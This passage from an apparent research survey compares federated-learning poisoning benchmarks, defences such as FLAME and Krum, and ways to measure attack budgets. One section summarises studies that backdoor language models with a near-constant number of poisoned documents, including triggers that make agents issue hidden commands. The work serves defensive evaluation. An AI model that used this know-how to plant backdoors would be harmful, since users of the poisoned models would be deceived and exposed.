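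XFED removes the need for coordination, but the attacker must still infect a fifth of the clients, which is 200,000 phones in a federation of a million. Mouri and colleagues point to real malware that spread widely and acted silently, but their attack on a service like Gboard is hypothetical, and they don't show that anyone could infect such a large share of one app's users. The 2022 objection that such an attacker would have more profitable things to do still applies.

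Low ratios remain the better assumption for well-protected services with very many users, but the replies make a convincing case for testing 10% or 20% wherever signing up a new client is easy.

### Matching the ratio to the deployment

In a cross-silo system, low ratios of compromised clients may not be possible. If ten hospitals train a model together, one compromised hospital is 10% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unrealistic here because the members have contracts and professional security staff, but they didn't test it. Their experiments with 50 institutions covered only data poisoning, which had negligible effects even with plain averaging. A break-in at one hospital may well be unlikely, but if one led to model poisoning, plain averaging would offer no protection.

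High ratios of malicious clients are also useful as stress tests, because they show where a defence breaks, but much of the literature still uses them by default. *FedNIA* (2025), for example, assumes that all clients take part in every round and that just under half may be malicious. A result at 48% is useful if the paper calls it a stress test and also gives results at a ratio its intended users might face.

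| Deployment | Ratio to test | What else matters |
|---|---|---|
| A few institutions under contract | One hostile member, then two or more | Full participation, accuracy at each institution |
| An app with weak checks on new clients | 10–20%, mostly fake clients | Client sampling, attackers with little real data |
| A very large service with strong checks | Up to 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning | Realistic round sizes, accuracy without an attack, final as well as peak accuracy |

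FLPoison's main results fit none of these rows exactly. The setting with 4 hostile clients out of 20 could represent a consortium in which several members have turned hostile, while the one with 24 out of 50 is a stress test. Neither uses client sampling, which BackFed includes. FLPoison's separate test with 5 hostile clients out of 50 is closer to a consortium with few attackers, but it covers only four defences.

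## What do other federated benchmarks cover, and why do their verdicts differ?

FLPoison is one of several open-source benchmarks for poisoning in federated learning. Blades and ByzFL focus on untargeted attacks, while FedSecurity, part of the FedML federated-learning library, also covers language-model training. BackFed, the backdoor benchmark by Dao and colleagues, overlaps most with FLPoison. Both test many of the same attacks and defences with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, yet their conclusions about FLAME, one of the best-known defences, are opposite.

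### What the two largest backdoor comparisons cover

| | FLPoison | BackFed |
|---|---|---|
| Data in the published results | Digits, small photographs | Small photographs, handwritten characters, tweets, Reddit posts |
| Attacks | 15, eight of them untargeted | 14, all for planting backdoors |
| Defences | 17 | 17 |
| Clients | All 20 or 50 in every round | 10 to 100 per round, out of 100 to 660,120 |
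| Naturally divided data | None | By writer or by user |
| Triggers optimised against the model | None | A3FL and IBA |
| Attacks built for a particular defence | One, against Krum | None in the main tests |
| Clean data at the server | Yes, for FLTrust | Not allowed |
| Repeated runs | None reported | None reported |

BackFed partly fills several of FLPoison's gaps. On text, Dao and colleagues tested an attack but no defences. Hostile clients poisoned all their examples and scaled up their updates, and the attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 95% for 200 rounds after the attack stopped. This shows that the two text models are vulnerable, but it doesn't help anyone choose a defence for them.

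Neither benchmark includes tabular data, such as the loan records or network traffic discussed earlier. Dao and colleagues say BackFed also lacks time series and medical data. *Bkd-FedGNN* covers graphs, which both benchmarks also lack, by planting backdoors in federated neural networks that classify whole graphs or single nodes.

A larger gap is vertical federated learning, in which the parties hold different columns of one table. A bank might know its customers' incomes while a shop knows what the same people buy. Each party trains its own part of the model, so the server doesn't receive interchangeable updates. The median and Krum work by comparing such updates, so they can't be used here, and a ranking from FLPoison or BackFed doesn't apply.

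ByzFL does better on two of the rows, with its Opt-ALIE attack and its three training seeds.

### How BackFed runs a test

The figures below come from the 2025 preprint. Dao and colleagues have since revised the paper, and the programme of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, lists it under a slightly different title. The new abstract puts more emphasis on errors in attack code and on attacks that take too long to run, so some of the numbers may have changed too.

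On CIFAR-10, a test has four stages:

1. One hundred clients train a ResNet-18 for 2,000 rounds with plain averaging and no attack. It reaches 74% accuracy.
2. The server switches on the defence and trains for another 300 rounds, still without an attack.
3. For 300 rounds, ten of the 100 clients are hostile. The server samples ten clients at random each round, and any hostile client it happens to pick poisons 20 of the 64 images in each batch.
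4. The hostile clients stop, and training continues for 300 more rounds.

The second stage is a warm-up, because some defences change how the model trains even when nobody attacks. Norm clipping, for example, limits how far the global model moves in each round, which also affects the next round's updates. Without a warm-up, the test would mix the effect of the attack with the effect of switching rules.

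Dao and colleagues set the server learning rate to 0.1 for every defence that has one, so the server moves only a tenth of the way towards the clients' average. In a separate test with plain averaging, the model learned the backdoor faster at a higher rate, but also lost it faster once the attack stopped.

They report three main scores: the ASR averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack, the highest ASR in any round, and the backdoor's lifespan, which is the number of rounds after the attack for which the ASR stays above 50%.

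Lifespan can be misleading. Under plain averaging on CIFAR-10, the edge-case attack had a late ASR of 46.6% but a lifespan of zero, because its ASR was already below the threshold when the attack ended. An attack that held steady at 49% for 300 rounds would also score zero. A lifespan of 299 means only that the test ended before the ASR fell below the threshold.

The late average can also be misleading. Robust learning rate (RLR), a defence that reverses the server's step for parameters on which too few clients agree, had a late ASR of 2.8% against the edge-case attack, but the listed lifespan is 133 rounds and the highest ASR is 100%. The ASR must have varied widely from round to round and happened to be low during the 30 rounds averaged.

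To measure clean accuracy, Dao and colleagues train a new model from scratch with each defence and no attack. Plain averaging reached 74.8% and norm clipping 73.3%, but the median reached only 54.1%, RLR 27.9% and FoolsGold 10.2%. RLR was the only robust aggregation rule that noticeably weakened IBA, the strongest attack in the benchmark, but it greatly reduced clean accuracy.

Running times also differ between the two benchmarks. FoolsGold was among the slowest defences in FLPoison's timing test, but in BackFed it took only 0.58 seconds, compared with 0.35 for plain averaging. Fixed overheads probably hide much of the difference in BackFed. Seconds per round on stated hardware would be more useful than a ratio to plain averaging.

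### One big attack or many small ones

Papers on federated backdoors differ in when the attackers take part. In some, they attack in a single round and scale up their updates. In others, one hostile client takes part at fixed intervals, or all the hostile clients take part in every round for a while. Dao and colleagues tried a single-round attack alongside their main one, and the defences ranked in a completely different order against it. The table shows the ASR, in percent, for a fixed patch on CIFAR-10.

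| Server rule | Repeated attack, random sampling | Single scaled attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2 | 99.4 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 75.8 |
| Median | 59.5 | 49.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 0.8 |
| Norm clipping | 48.9 | 0.0 |

Krum is by far the best of these against the repeated attack and the worst of the four defences against the single one. Dao and colleagues explain that scaled updates lie far from the honest ones but close to each other, and Krum selects updates that are close to others. Norm clipping does better against the single attack than the repeated one, because it removes the scaling but barely changes an update of ordinary length. Krum does not always fail against the single attack, however, which reached only 0.6% against it on FEMNIST.

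### Triggers that work before any poisoning

A3FL adjusts its patch to suit the current global model, and IBA trains a second network to generate the trigger, so neither uses a fixed patch. IBA reached a 100% success rate against almost every defence on CIFAR-10. Dao and colleagues conclude that existing defences can't reliably stop such attacks.

Poisoning doesn't account for all of that 100%, because the trigger works as an adversarial example even against a clean model. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was as high as 60% before the attackers had poisoned anything. This also explains why IBA still succeeded every time against Multi-Krum, which removed about 82% of the malicious updates. Even a perfect filter might have left an ASR of 60%, so the fair baseline for an optimised trigger is its ASR against a clean model.

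### Why FLAME looks good in one benchmark and useless in the other

Zhang and colleagues name FLAME, which filters and clips updates and then adds noise, as the best defence against data poisoning. But in BackFed, a fixed patch succeeded against it 84.2% of the time. In *Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) ran FLAME with five seeds in conditions close to BackFed's, and their results help narrow down the cause of this difference.

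The next table gives the ASR on CIFAR-10 in percent. The FLPoison column is for FedOpt with non-IID data, the setting closest to the other two.

| Server rule | FLPoison, average of seven attacks | BackFed, fixed patch | Lian and colleagues, fixed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 55.8 | 58.2 | – |
| Krum | 10.5 | 5.1 | – |
| Multi-Krum | 8.2 | 12.2 | 9.4 |
| Norm clipping | 58.3 | 48.9 | 71.5 (with noise) |
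| Median | 59.2 | 59.5 | – |
| RFA | 57.6 | 81.0 | – |
| Trimmed mean | 61.7 | 82.6 | – |
| FLAME | 20.3 | 84.2 | 27.7 |

Despite their very different setups, the benchmarks agree on most rows, with FLAME the exception. Krum and Multi-Krum do well wherever they appear, while norm clipping and the median offer little protection.

BackFed's own detection figures show what went wrong there. In rounds with at least one hostile client, FLAME removed 11.5% of the malicious updates, and only 4.1% of the updates it removed were malicious. Let $k$ be the number of clients in a round, $m$ the average number of hostile ones, $r$ the share of malicious updates that a filter catches (its recall) and $p$ the share of removed updates that are malicious (its precision). The hostile share of the updates that remain is then roughly

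$$\frac{m(1-r)}{k-mr/p}.$$

With ten of 100 clients hostile and ten sampled, about 67% of rounds include a hostile client, and those rounds have 1.5 of them on average. FLAME therefore removed about four clients per round, nearly all of them honest, and raised the hostile share from 15% to 23%. The same estimate for BackFed's other detectors gives this:

| Detector | Malicious updates removed (%) | Estimated hostile share afterwards (%) | ASR (%) |
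|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 83.0 | 3 | 12.2 |
| RFLBAT | 36.2 | 12 | 39.0 |
| FLDetector | 20.0 | 13 | 51.9 |
| None (plain averaging) | 0 | 15 | 58.2 |
| DeepSight | 10.4 | 17 | 68.2 |
| FLAME | 11.5 | 23 | 84.2 |
| BackdoorIndicator | 66.6 | 71 | 81.6 |

The ASR rises almost in step with the hostile share. The shares are estimates, since the calculation treats precision and recall as totals over all rounds, and the fit is looser for the distributed trigger. But they explain how FLAME could do worse than no defence. Its filter threw out honest clients, and its clipping and noise didn't make up for that.

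Multi-Krum did well on CIFAR-10, but Dao and colleagues gave it the exact number of hostile clients in each round, which no real server knows and none of the other detectors received. The exact count probably wasn't decisive on that dataset, because Lian and colleagues got a similar result with a fixed guess of two attackers. Multi-Krum did far worse on FEMNIST, where only 26% of the updates it removed were malicious.

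The setups of FLPoison and BackFed differ in at least six ways that could help explain why FLAME favoured the attackers.

| Difference | FLPoison (FedOpt) | BackFed | Could it explain FLAME's failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the score covers | Seven attacks | One fixed patch | Partly |
| Clients in a round | All 20 | 10 of 100 | Not alone |
| Hostile clients | 20% | 10% | Unlikely, since fewer should be easier |
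| When the attack starts | Apparently with training | After 2,000 clean rounds | Not alone |
| Server learning rate | 1 | 0.1 | Untested for FLAME |
| Code and settings for FLAME | Own version | Own version | Possibly |

An average of 20.3% over seven attacks could mean that one attack succeeded every time and the other six hardly ever did. The average also includes label flipping and alternating minimisation, which barely worked on CIFAR-10. The right figure to compare with 84.2% is FLAME's result against BadNets alone, which Zhang and colleagues don't publish.

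Lian and colleagues also sampled ten of 100 clients, split CIFAR-10 with $\alpha=0.5$, used a ResNet-18 and attacked a model that was already trained. FLAME rejected about 78% of the malicious updates and left an ASR of 27.7%, so sampling clients and starting the attack late are not enough to break it.

Their attack differed from BackFed's in other ways. Only four of the 100 clients were hostile, and these poisoned five images per batch instead of 20. The hostile clients also trained for six local epochs, while honest clients trained for two. The extra training probably made the hostile updates longer and more distinctive, which may have made them easier for FLAME to counter. Nobody has varied these settings one at a time with FLAME, so any explanation of its failure in BackFed is still a guess.

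Dao and colleagues warn that FLAME's clustering step is sensitive to its settings, such as the minimum cluster size, and that a poor choice could make it reject honest clients. The choice matters more when there are only ten updates to cluster than when there are 20 or 50.

The trimmed mean and RFA also did worse than plain averaging in BackFed, and the server learning rate may be the reason. With plain averaging, the fixed patch peaked at 70.5% and then survived for 263 rounds. With the trimmed mean it peaked at 94.6% and survived for 20 rounds, and with RFA it peaked at 95.9% and survived for 70. Dao and colleagues found the same higher peak and quicker recovery when they raised the server's rate. If the trimmed mean and RFA effectively ran at a rate of 1 while plain averaging ran at 0.1, the comparison would reflect the rate more than the rules. The pattern doesn't hold on FEMNIST, where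 the backdoor lasted 156 rounds past the attack window with RFA, against 48 with plain averaging. The configuration files should show which rates were used.

### Is a split trigger stronger?

Zhang and colleagues list DBA, the attack that splits a patch among the hostile clients, among the most powerful in FLPoison, while Dao and colleagues call it ineffective in realistic conditions. The scores conflict less than the descriptions do (ASR in percent):

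| Test | Whole patch | Split patch |
|---|---|---|
| FLPoison, CIFAR-10, average over server rules | 74.2 | 63.3 |
| FLPoison, MNIST, average over server rules | 73.3 | 39.6 |
| BackFed, CIFAR-10, plain averaging | 58.2 | 37.8 |
| BackFed, FEMNIST, plain averaging | 65.2 | 0.2 |

The whole patch beats DBA every time, and it also does so in each of FLPoison's eight combinations of dataset, algorithm and split. DBA is strong in FLPoison only compared with attacks such as label flipping.

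Dao and colleagues attribute DBA's weakness to BackFed's random sampling, which has the attackers take part at different times. In the 2020 paper that introduced DBA, all the attackers took part together, so the pieces of the patch reinforced one another. When Dao and colleagues forced the attackers to take part together, DBA became stronger and lasted longer. But a whole patch might gain just as much from this, and in FLPoison, where every attacker joins every round, the split patch still does worse than the whole one.

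Lian and colleagues have a better explanation for the attack's reputation, which is that it used more attackers than its baseline. The 2020 paper compared four attackers, each using one piece of the patch, with one attacker using the whole patch, so it changed the number of attackers and the trigger at once. Lian and colleagues added the missing case, four attackers who all use the whole patch, and completed more than 850 runs. Going from one attacker to four or more raised the attack success rate in every seed, by between 7.5 and 83.4 points on average. When both versions had the same tuning, splitting the patch among the same attackers changed the success rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points.

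They also repeated the original experiment, in which attackers send scaled updates one after another. After 100 clean rounds, ASR was 8.5 points higher with the split patch than with a single attacker who injected once, much as the 2020 paper reported. With four attackers using the whole patch, it was 22.8 points higher. A single attacker who injected four times came within 6.1 points of those four, so most of the benefit came from the number of injections.

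The near-zero result on FEMNIST probably has another cause. BackFed holds the total number of trigger pixels constant, so each hostile client in that test trains on only about four. Lian and colleagues found that on small networks for greyscale images, a split patch often failed when hostile clients trained for two local epochs, and scored up to 56 points below the whole patch. With four or six epochs, it worked in nearly every seed. BackFed's FEMNIST test uses a similar small network, so DBA may have been under-trained.

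The placement of DBA's pieces also affects how well the attack works. They normally sit close together in one corner of the image. When Lian and colleagues moved them to the four corners, the split patch beat the whole one on CIFAR-10 in every seed, by 16.6 points after 100 clean rounds. Neither FLPoison nor BackFed reports a test of that layout, so their unfavourable conclusions about splitting may apply only to the usual layout.

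A defence test that uses only the assembled patch can also miss a model's response to individual pieces. In the later experiments, no model needed all the pieces to activate the backdoor, although Dao and colleagues describe DBA's backdoor as activating only when all are present. For models trained on pieces, the best single piece typically reached 86% of the full patch's ASR, compared with 19% for models trained on the whole patch. Measuring each piece separately requires no extra training.

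### Errors in published attack code

Some disagreements may come from mistakes in code. Dao and colleagues reviewed the official code for several attacks and found errors that made them look stronger than they are:

- Most of the attacks added the trigger after preprocessing, the mistake that FLPoison may share.
- A3FL's code allowed pixel values outside the range that real inputs can have. The attack became significantly weaker after a correction.
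- The code for 3DFed, an attack designed to evade detection, contained a faulty copy of the DeepSight defence. The fault impaired DeepSight's ability to spot malicious updates.
- Neurotoxin's code used the same data to train the backdoor and to test it.

Dao and colleagues don't give before-and-after figures for these errors, so their size is hard to judge. In BackFed, presumably with the correction in place, A3FL still reached 96.9% against plain averaging on CIFAR-10 and 60.1% on FEMNIST, so its strength on CIFAR-10 wasn't only an artefact of the errors.

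All four errors favour the attacker. If a defence withstood one of these attacks in an earlier paper, that result still holds, but a defence that failed against one is worth retesting.

Defence code can also contain mistakes. In the first version of their experiments, Lian and colleagues passed batch-normalisation statistics through the defences. These are running averages that a network such as ResNet-18 keeps about its activations, not trained parameters, so a defence that measures distances or adds noise can mishandle them. The mistake broke all the defence runs on CIFAR-10, which they corrected and repeated. FLPoison and BackFed both use ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, so it is worth checking how they handle these statistics, particularly in FLAME. A tester could save the clients' updates from one round and run both benchmarks' versions of FLAME on them. With the same settings, both should reject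 the same clients.

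## Can one protocol serve tables, images and federated training?

FLPoison and BackFed report conflicting results for FLAME even on the same photographs. Comparing results from a loan table, a photo classifier and a phone keyboard is even harder, because the attacks and the information each defence receives differ. But part of a test protocol doesn't depend on the kind of data, so researchers could use it unchanged in all three settings.

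### What every setting can share

A written threat model works in all three settings if it always includes the same kinds of information about the attacker and the defender. The details will differ, but readers can then see whether two tests are comparable.

Every seed can also have the same four runs:

| | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | Clean baseline | Undefended baseline |
| Defence | Cost of the defence | Protection from the attack |

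Without all four, the results are easy to misread. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) describes an attack on models trained on tables. Once the budget reached 10% on the Spambase table and 15% on the College table, the poisoned models' predictions were almost uncorrelated with the right answers. Accuracy was also low on a third table, Smarket, but it had been low before the attack, so the Smarket result isn't evidence that the attack succeeded.

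The baselines add little work because all the defences share the undefended runs. Testing 17 defences against 15 attacks takes 255 runs per set-up and seed. Adding an undefended model and an attack-free condition brings the total to $18\times16=288$ runs, or 13% more.

The reporting format and the rules for tuning and pairing seeds also carry over, although in federated learning a seed also has to fix the data split and the choice of hostile clients. For each defence, attack and seed, a results file could list the scores from the four runs, the number and share of poisoned examples, the settings the researchers tried, the information the defence received and whether training collapsed. Other people could then calculate whichever summary they prefer.

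### What has to differ

| | Tables | Images | Federated learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits the attacker can make | Legal values in the columns the attacker controls | A small change to each pixel, or a patch | Any change to a hostile client's data, and sometimes to its update |
| Typical trigger | A combination of column values | A patch or a faint pattern | Either of these, sometimes split among clients |
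| What the defender sees | Every row | Every image | Each client's update, or only the total |
| Natural unit of budget | Rows, counted by class | Images, counted by class | Clients, and examples within each client |
| Scores on ordinary inputs | Prediction error, or recall and precision | Accuracy | Accuracy overall and for each client |

The kinds of edits an attacker is allowed to make can matter as much as the budget. In the attack on logistic regression, each poisoned value only had to stay within a fixed range, so the attacker could create combinations of values that never occur in clean data. According to the paper, this may give the poisoned rows substantial influence. An attacker who also had to preserve the relations between columns might need a bigger budget to do the same damage.

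What the defender can see determines which defences can run. TRIM needs the rows themselves, which a federated server never receives. Krum needs each client's update, which the server can't see if the system uses secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) points out that secure aggregation rules out every defence that inspects the training data or the clients' models. Krum, the median and FLAME are all in that group. CRFL should still work, because it clips the combined model and adds noise to it.

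Some defences also need information from earlier rounds. Zhang and colleagues describe how FoolsGold adds up each client's updates over many rounds. Like FLDetector, it therefore suits only federations whose clients take part repeatedly.

Clients could run a data filter themselves. This might help an honest hospital that has unknowingly collected poisoned records, but a hostile client would skip the filter. Papers call both cases data poisoning in federated learning, so a written threat model should specify which one it covers.

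### One defence on both tables and images

None of the large benchmarks described above tests defences on all three kinds of problem. *CRFL* (2021) comes closer, covering MNIST, EMNIST (a larger set of handwritten digits and letters) and a table of 1.4 million Lending Club loans, all in federated training. The learning rate was the same for all three datasets, but the attack had to change. On the images, the trigger was a pattern of pixels. On the loans, the attackers raised the values in two columns that count overdue accounts and changed the label to "Does not meet the credit policy". They poisoned 5% of each of their batches for the loans and MNIST, but 2.5% for EMNIST.

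*A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) describes a test that divides the same company's loans among 51 clients by the borrower's state, as if 51 banks were training one model. Unlike a Dirichlet split, this is a natural one, which gives a federated test on tables some realism.

Both papers use only federated training in these experiments, so they can't show whether a defence's rank carries over from central training. Clipping and noise can run in either setting, so a simple test could compare them on the same loan table, first with all the rows in one place and then with the rows divided by state.

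### Converting budgets

Central tests state the share of poisoned examples, while federated tests usually state the share of hostile clients. To convert one into the other, let client $k$ hold $n_k$ examples and let each client in the hostile group $M$ poison a share $\rho$ of its own. The poisoned share of all training examples is then

$$\frac{\rho\sum_{k\in M} n_k}{\sum_k n_k}.$$

If every client holds the same amount of data, this is just the adversary ratio multiplied by $\rho$. With FLPoison's 20 poisoned images per batch of 64 and 10 of 50 clients hostile, the overall share is

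$$\frac{10}{50}\times\frac{20}{64}=6.25\%,$$

and with 10% of clients hostile it is about 3.1%. If the ten hostile clients happened to hold 40% of the data instead of 20%, the share would double to 12.5%.

The next table reverses the conversion, showing how many of 50 equal clients would have to be hostile to match each of BackdoorBench's ratios if each hostile client poisoned 20 images per batch.

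| Poison ratio in central training | Hostile clients out of 50 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.16 |
| 0.5% | 0.8 |
| 1% | 1.6 |
| 5% | 8 |
| 10% | 16 |

In a federation of 50 clients, the two lowest ratios each amount to less than one client, so the federation can reproduce them only if its hostile clients poison fewer images.

These shares measure how much of the training data is poisoned at any moment, and the same share can correspond to different numbers of distinct poisoned images. Ten of 50 clients hold 10,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. If these clients poison a fixed 31.25% of their images, 3,125 images are poisoned. If the code instead picks 20 new images to poison in each batch, all 10,000 may be poisoned at some point, although the share at any moment is still 6.25%.

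### Why equal shares don't give equal power

If an attacker spreads the same 6.25% over all 50 clients, every batch of 64 contains four poisoned images, so there is no clean majority of updates for the median. If the poison is in only ten clients, 40 clean updates remain. Plain averaging of single gradients would give about the same result in both cases, but a robust rule could succeed in one and fail in the other.

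A hostile client can also alter its update. If one client out of 50 poisons 20 images per batch, about 0.6% of all training examples are poisoned, but the client can also use model replacement, which scales up its update to offset the averaging. Someone who poisons 0.6% of a central dataset can't do this, because the model's owner computes every gradient.

In theory, data poisoning can achieve whatever a manipulated gradient can in certain personalised federated systems, where each client gets its own model. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves this for systems that are guaranteed to learn a nearly correct model from enough data. The survey *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) explains that the attacker does this by picking the model they want, inventing random inputs and labelling them as that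 model would.

The attacker in the proof can invent as much data as the attack needs. A limit of 20 images per batch prevents this, so the proof doesn't show that FLPoison's data poisoners are as strong as its model poisoners. It suggests that a federated test should state whether hostile clients may invent data and how much, since a cap on the poison ratio may be what keeps data poisoners weak.

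### Should the budget be a percentage or a count?

Measuring poison as a percentage of the dataset assumes that an attacker needs more poison when the dataset is larger. The main evidence against this comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter (a token is a word or part of one). The largest model therefore saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

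The researchers inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the training data. Each began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack worked if the trained model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as success.

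The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Stating the poisoning budget as a percentage would therefore have made the largest model look more than 20 times as vulnerable as the smallest, although the attacker did the same amount of work.

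Larger models learn from fewer examples, so their greater sensitivity might just have cancelled out the extra clean text. To check, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and the same number of poisoned documents was about as effective. When they fine-tuned an existing model with eight billion parameters, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the ASR for a given number of poisoned ones.

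How the poison was spread across batches did matter somewhat. When Souly and colleagues put more poisoned examples in each batch, the model had to see more of them in total before it learned the backdoor. They suspect the model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data. If the same is true of image models, FLPoison's hostile clients, which poison 31% of every batch, may be using their poison inefficiently.

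### How far the constant count holds

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) supports the finding for a different goal, getting a fine-tuned model to reveal its training data. In that setting, 100 poisoned samples were about as effective in a dataset of 10,000 examples as in one of 2,500.

The number itself depends on what the attacker wants. Anthropic, which took part in the 2025 study, limits the result to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) reports that about a thousand poisoned examples can be enough to make a fine-tuned agent issue a hidden command. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, attempted something similar by poisoning only the first stage of training, and needed far more:

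| Poisoned documents | ASR after all training stages |
|---|---|
| 250 | 0% in all five runs |
| 2,500 | 0% to 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6%, 0.8% and 20.8% for three model sizes |

The scoring favours the attacker, because a prompt counts as a success if any of 32 attempts produces the command. The behaviour was harder to teach than gibberish, and Hu and colleagues measured it after several further stages of clean training, whereas Souly and colleagues tested their models straight after pretraining. Either difference could explain the higher numbers. Each result comes from a single run, and three seeds in a related test gave results from 3.8% to 20.0%, so the spread in the last row may be partly due to chance.

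Untargeted damage is a different matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a language model predicts clean text when a share $\epsilon$ of its training tokens is corrupted. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed

$$\Delta(\epsilon)\approx C\epsilon^a,$$

where $C$ and $a$ changed with the model's size and the length of training. They compared models trained on similar amounts of text, so the count and the share rose together and the experiment can't fully separate them. But there is a good reason to expect the share to matter here. Training minimises an average loss over clean and corrupted examples, and more clean examples dilute the corrupted part of that average. A backdoor largely avoids this dilution, because clean examples hardly ever contain the trigger.

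The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) also supports measuring poison as a share of the training data. Suppose the most efficient learner needs $n$ clean examples to classify a particular input correctly. The conjecture is that, with $N$ training examples, no defence can tolerate more than $N/n$ poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. For a given input, this limit grows in proportion to the dataset. That is compatible with the constant count Souly and colleagues found, because $N/n$ is a ceiling for the best possible defence and they trained their models without one. According to *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023), the conjecture overestimates the power of untargeted attacks, since one set of poison may be unable to harm many different inputs at once.

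Neither a count nor a share measures how hard it is to place the poison. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment left on a web page has a 0.13% chance of reaching a language model's training data. At that rate, placing 250 poisoned documents requires attempts on about 190,000 pages, and the paper gives a range of 100,000 to a million. For some attackers, the number of pages they must try is a better measure of budget, as is the price of hostile phones in federated learning.

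Nobody should assume that 250 is also the right number for photographs or loans. In the image tests from 2021, a larger dataset with the same share of poison helped one attack and weakened another. The cheapest safeguard is to report both the count and the share. A benchmark could also test which one matters by adding two runs on a smaller dataset:

| Training images | Poisoned images | Share |
|---|---|---|
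| 50,000 | 500 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

If the first two runs give similar attack success, the count is the better predictor of it. If the first and third runs do, the share is the better predictor. The smaller dataset also produces a weaker model, so the clean baseline must be trained on an equally small dataset.

### Combining scores across settings

Once a defence has results on tables, images and federated learning, somebody will want a single number. The simplest is the average of the raw scores. Another option is to rank the defences in each setting and average the ranks. A third is the share of the attack's damage that the defence recovers:

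$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{defended accuracy}-\text{undefended accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}-\text{undefended accuracy}}$$

The undefended accuracy here is the accuracy under attack. A recovery of 100% means the defence restored accuracy to the clean baseline, and 0% means it did not improve accuracy at all.

In the invented example below, three defences can all run in every setting. The figures are percentages, with recovery in brackets.

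| Invented example | Tables | Images | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean baseline | 90 | 92 | 80 |
| Undefended baseline | 80 | 72 | 20 |
| Defence A | 81 (10) | 76 (20) | 74 (90) |
| Defence B | 89 (90) | 87 (75) | 26 (10) |
| Defence C | 88 (80) | 86 (70) | 50 (50) |

Each method picks a different winner:

| Invented example | Average accuracy | Average rank | Average recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
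| Defence A | **77.0** | 2.33 | 40 |
| Defence B | 67.3 | **1.67** | 58 |
| Defence C | 74.7 | 2.00 | **67** |

Defence A has the highest average raw accuracy because the federated attack does the most damage, so accuracy differs most between defences in that setting and those differences have the largest effect on the average. A barely helps on tabular or image data.

B wins on average rank because it beats C by one point on both tables and images, while its 24-point loss to C in federated learning counts as only one place. Ranks also depend on which other defences are compared. Adding two that do badly on tables and images but score between 26 and 50 in federated learning would worsen B's average rank to 2.33, and C would win.

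Recovery is the best of the three for this purpose because it gives each setting equal weight, whatever the size of the damage. It becomes unreliable when an attack does little harm. If the attack on tables had lowered accuracy by only one point, a chance difference of one point would change recovery by 100 percentage points. Researchers should leave recovery blank when an attack's damage is no larger than the variation between seeds.

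The calculation also needs a proper clean baseline, such as the attack-free accuracy of plain averaging alone. Zhang and colleagues publish attack-free accuracy only as an average over all the server rules. If that average is used as the baseline, FLTrust appears to recover 106% of the damage from model poisoning on CIFAR-10.

For backdoors, the same formula works with the ASR, as long as the baseline is the trigger's success rate on a clean model. That baseline was as high as 60% for BackFed's strongest trigger, so a defence that cut the ASR from 100% to 60% would have a recovery of 100%, rather than the 40% it would have with a baseline of zero. The loss of clean accuracy should still have its own column.

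Even a well-made overall score has few uses. A bank that trains on loan tables doesn't need to know how a defence performs on phones, so the first column is enough. The overall score matters mainly when designers claim that their defence works on any kind of data, and the lowest recovery is a stricter test of that claim than the average. In the example, the lowest recovery is 50% for C and 10% for both A and B.

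Most defences can't run in all three settings, so a full results table will have gaps. Krum, for example, is "not applicable" to a centrally stored table of loans, because there are no client updates for it to compare. Comparing two defences by their average scores is fair only if the averages cover just the settings where both can run.
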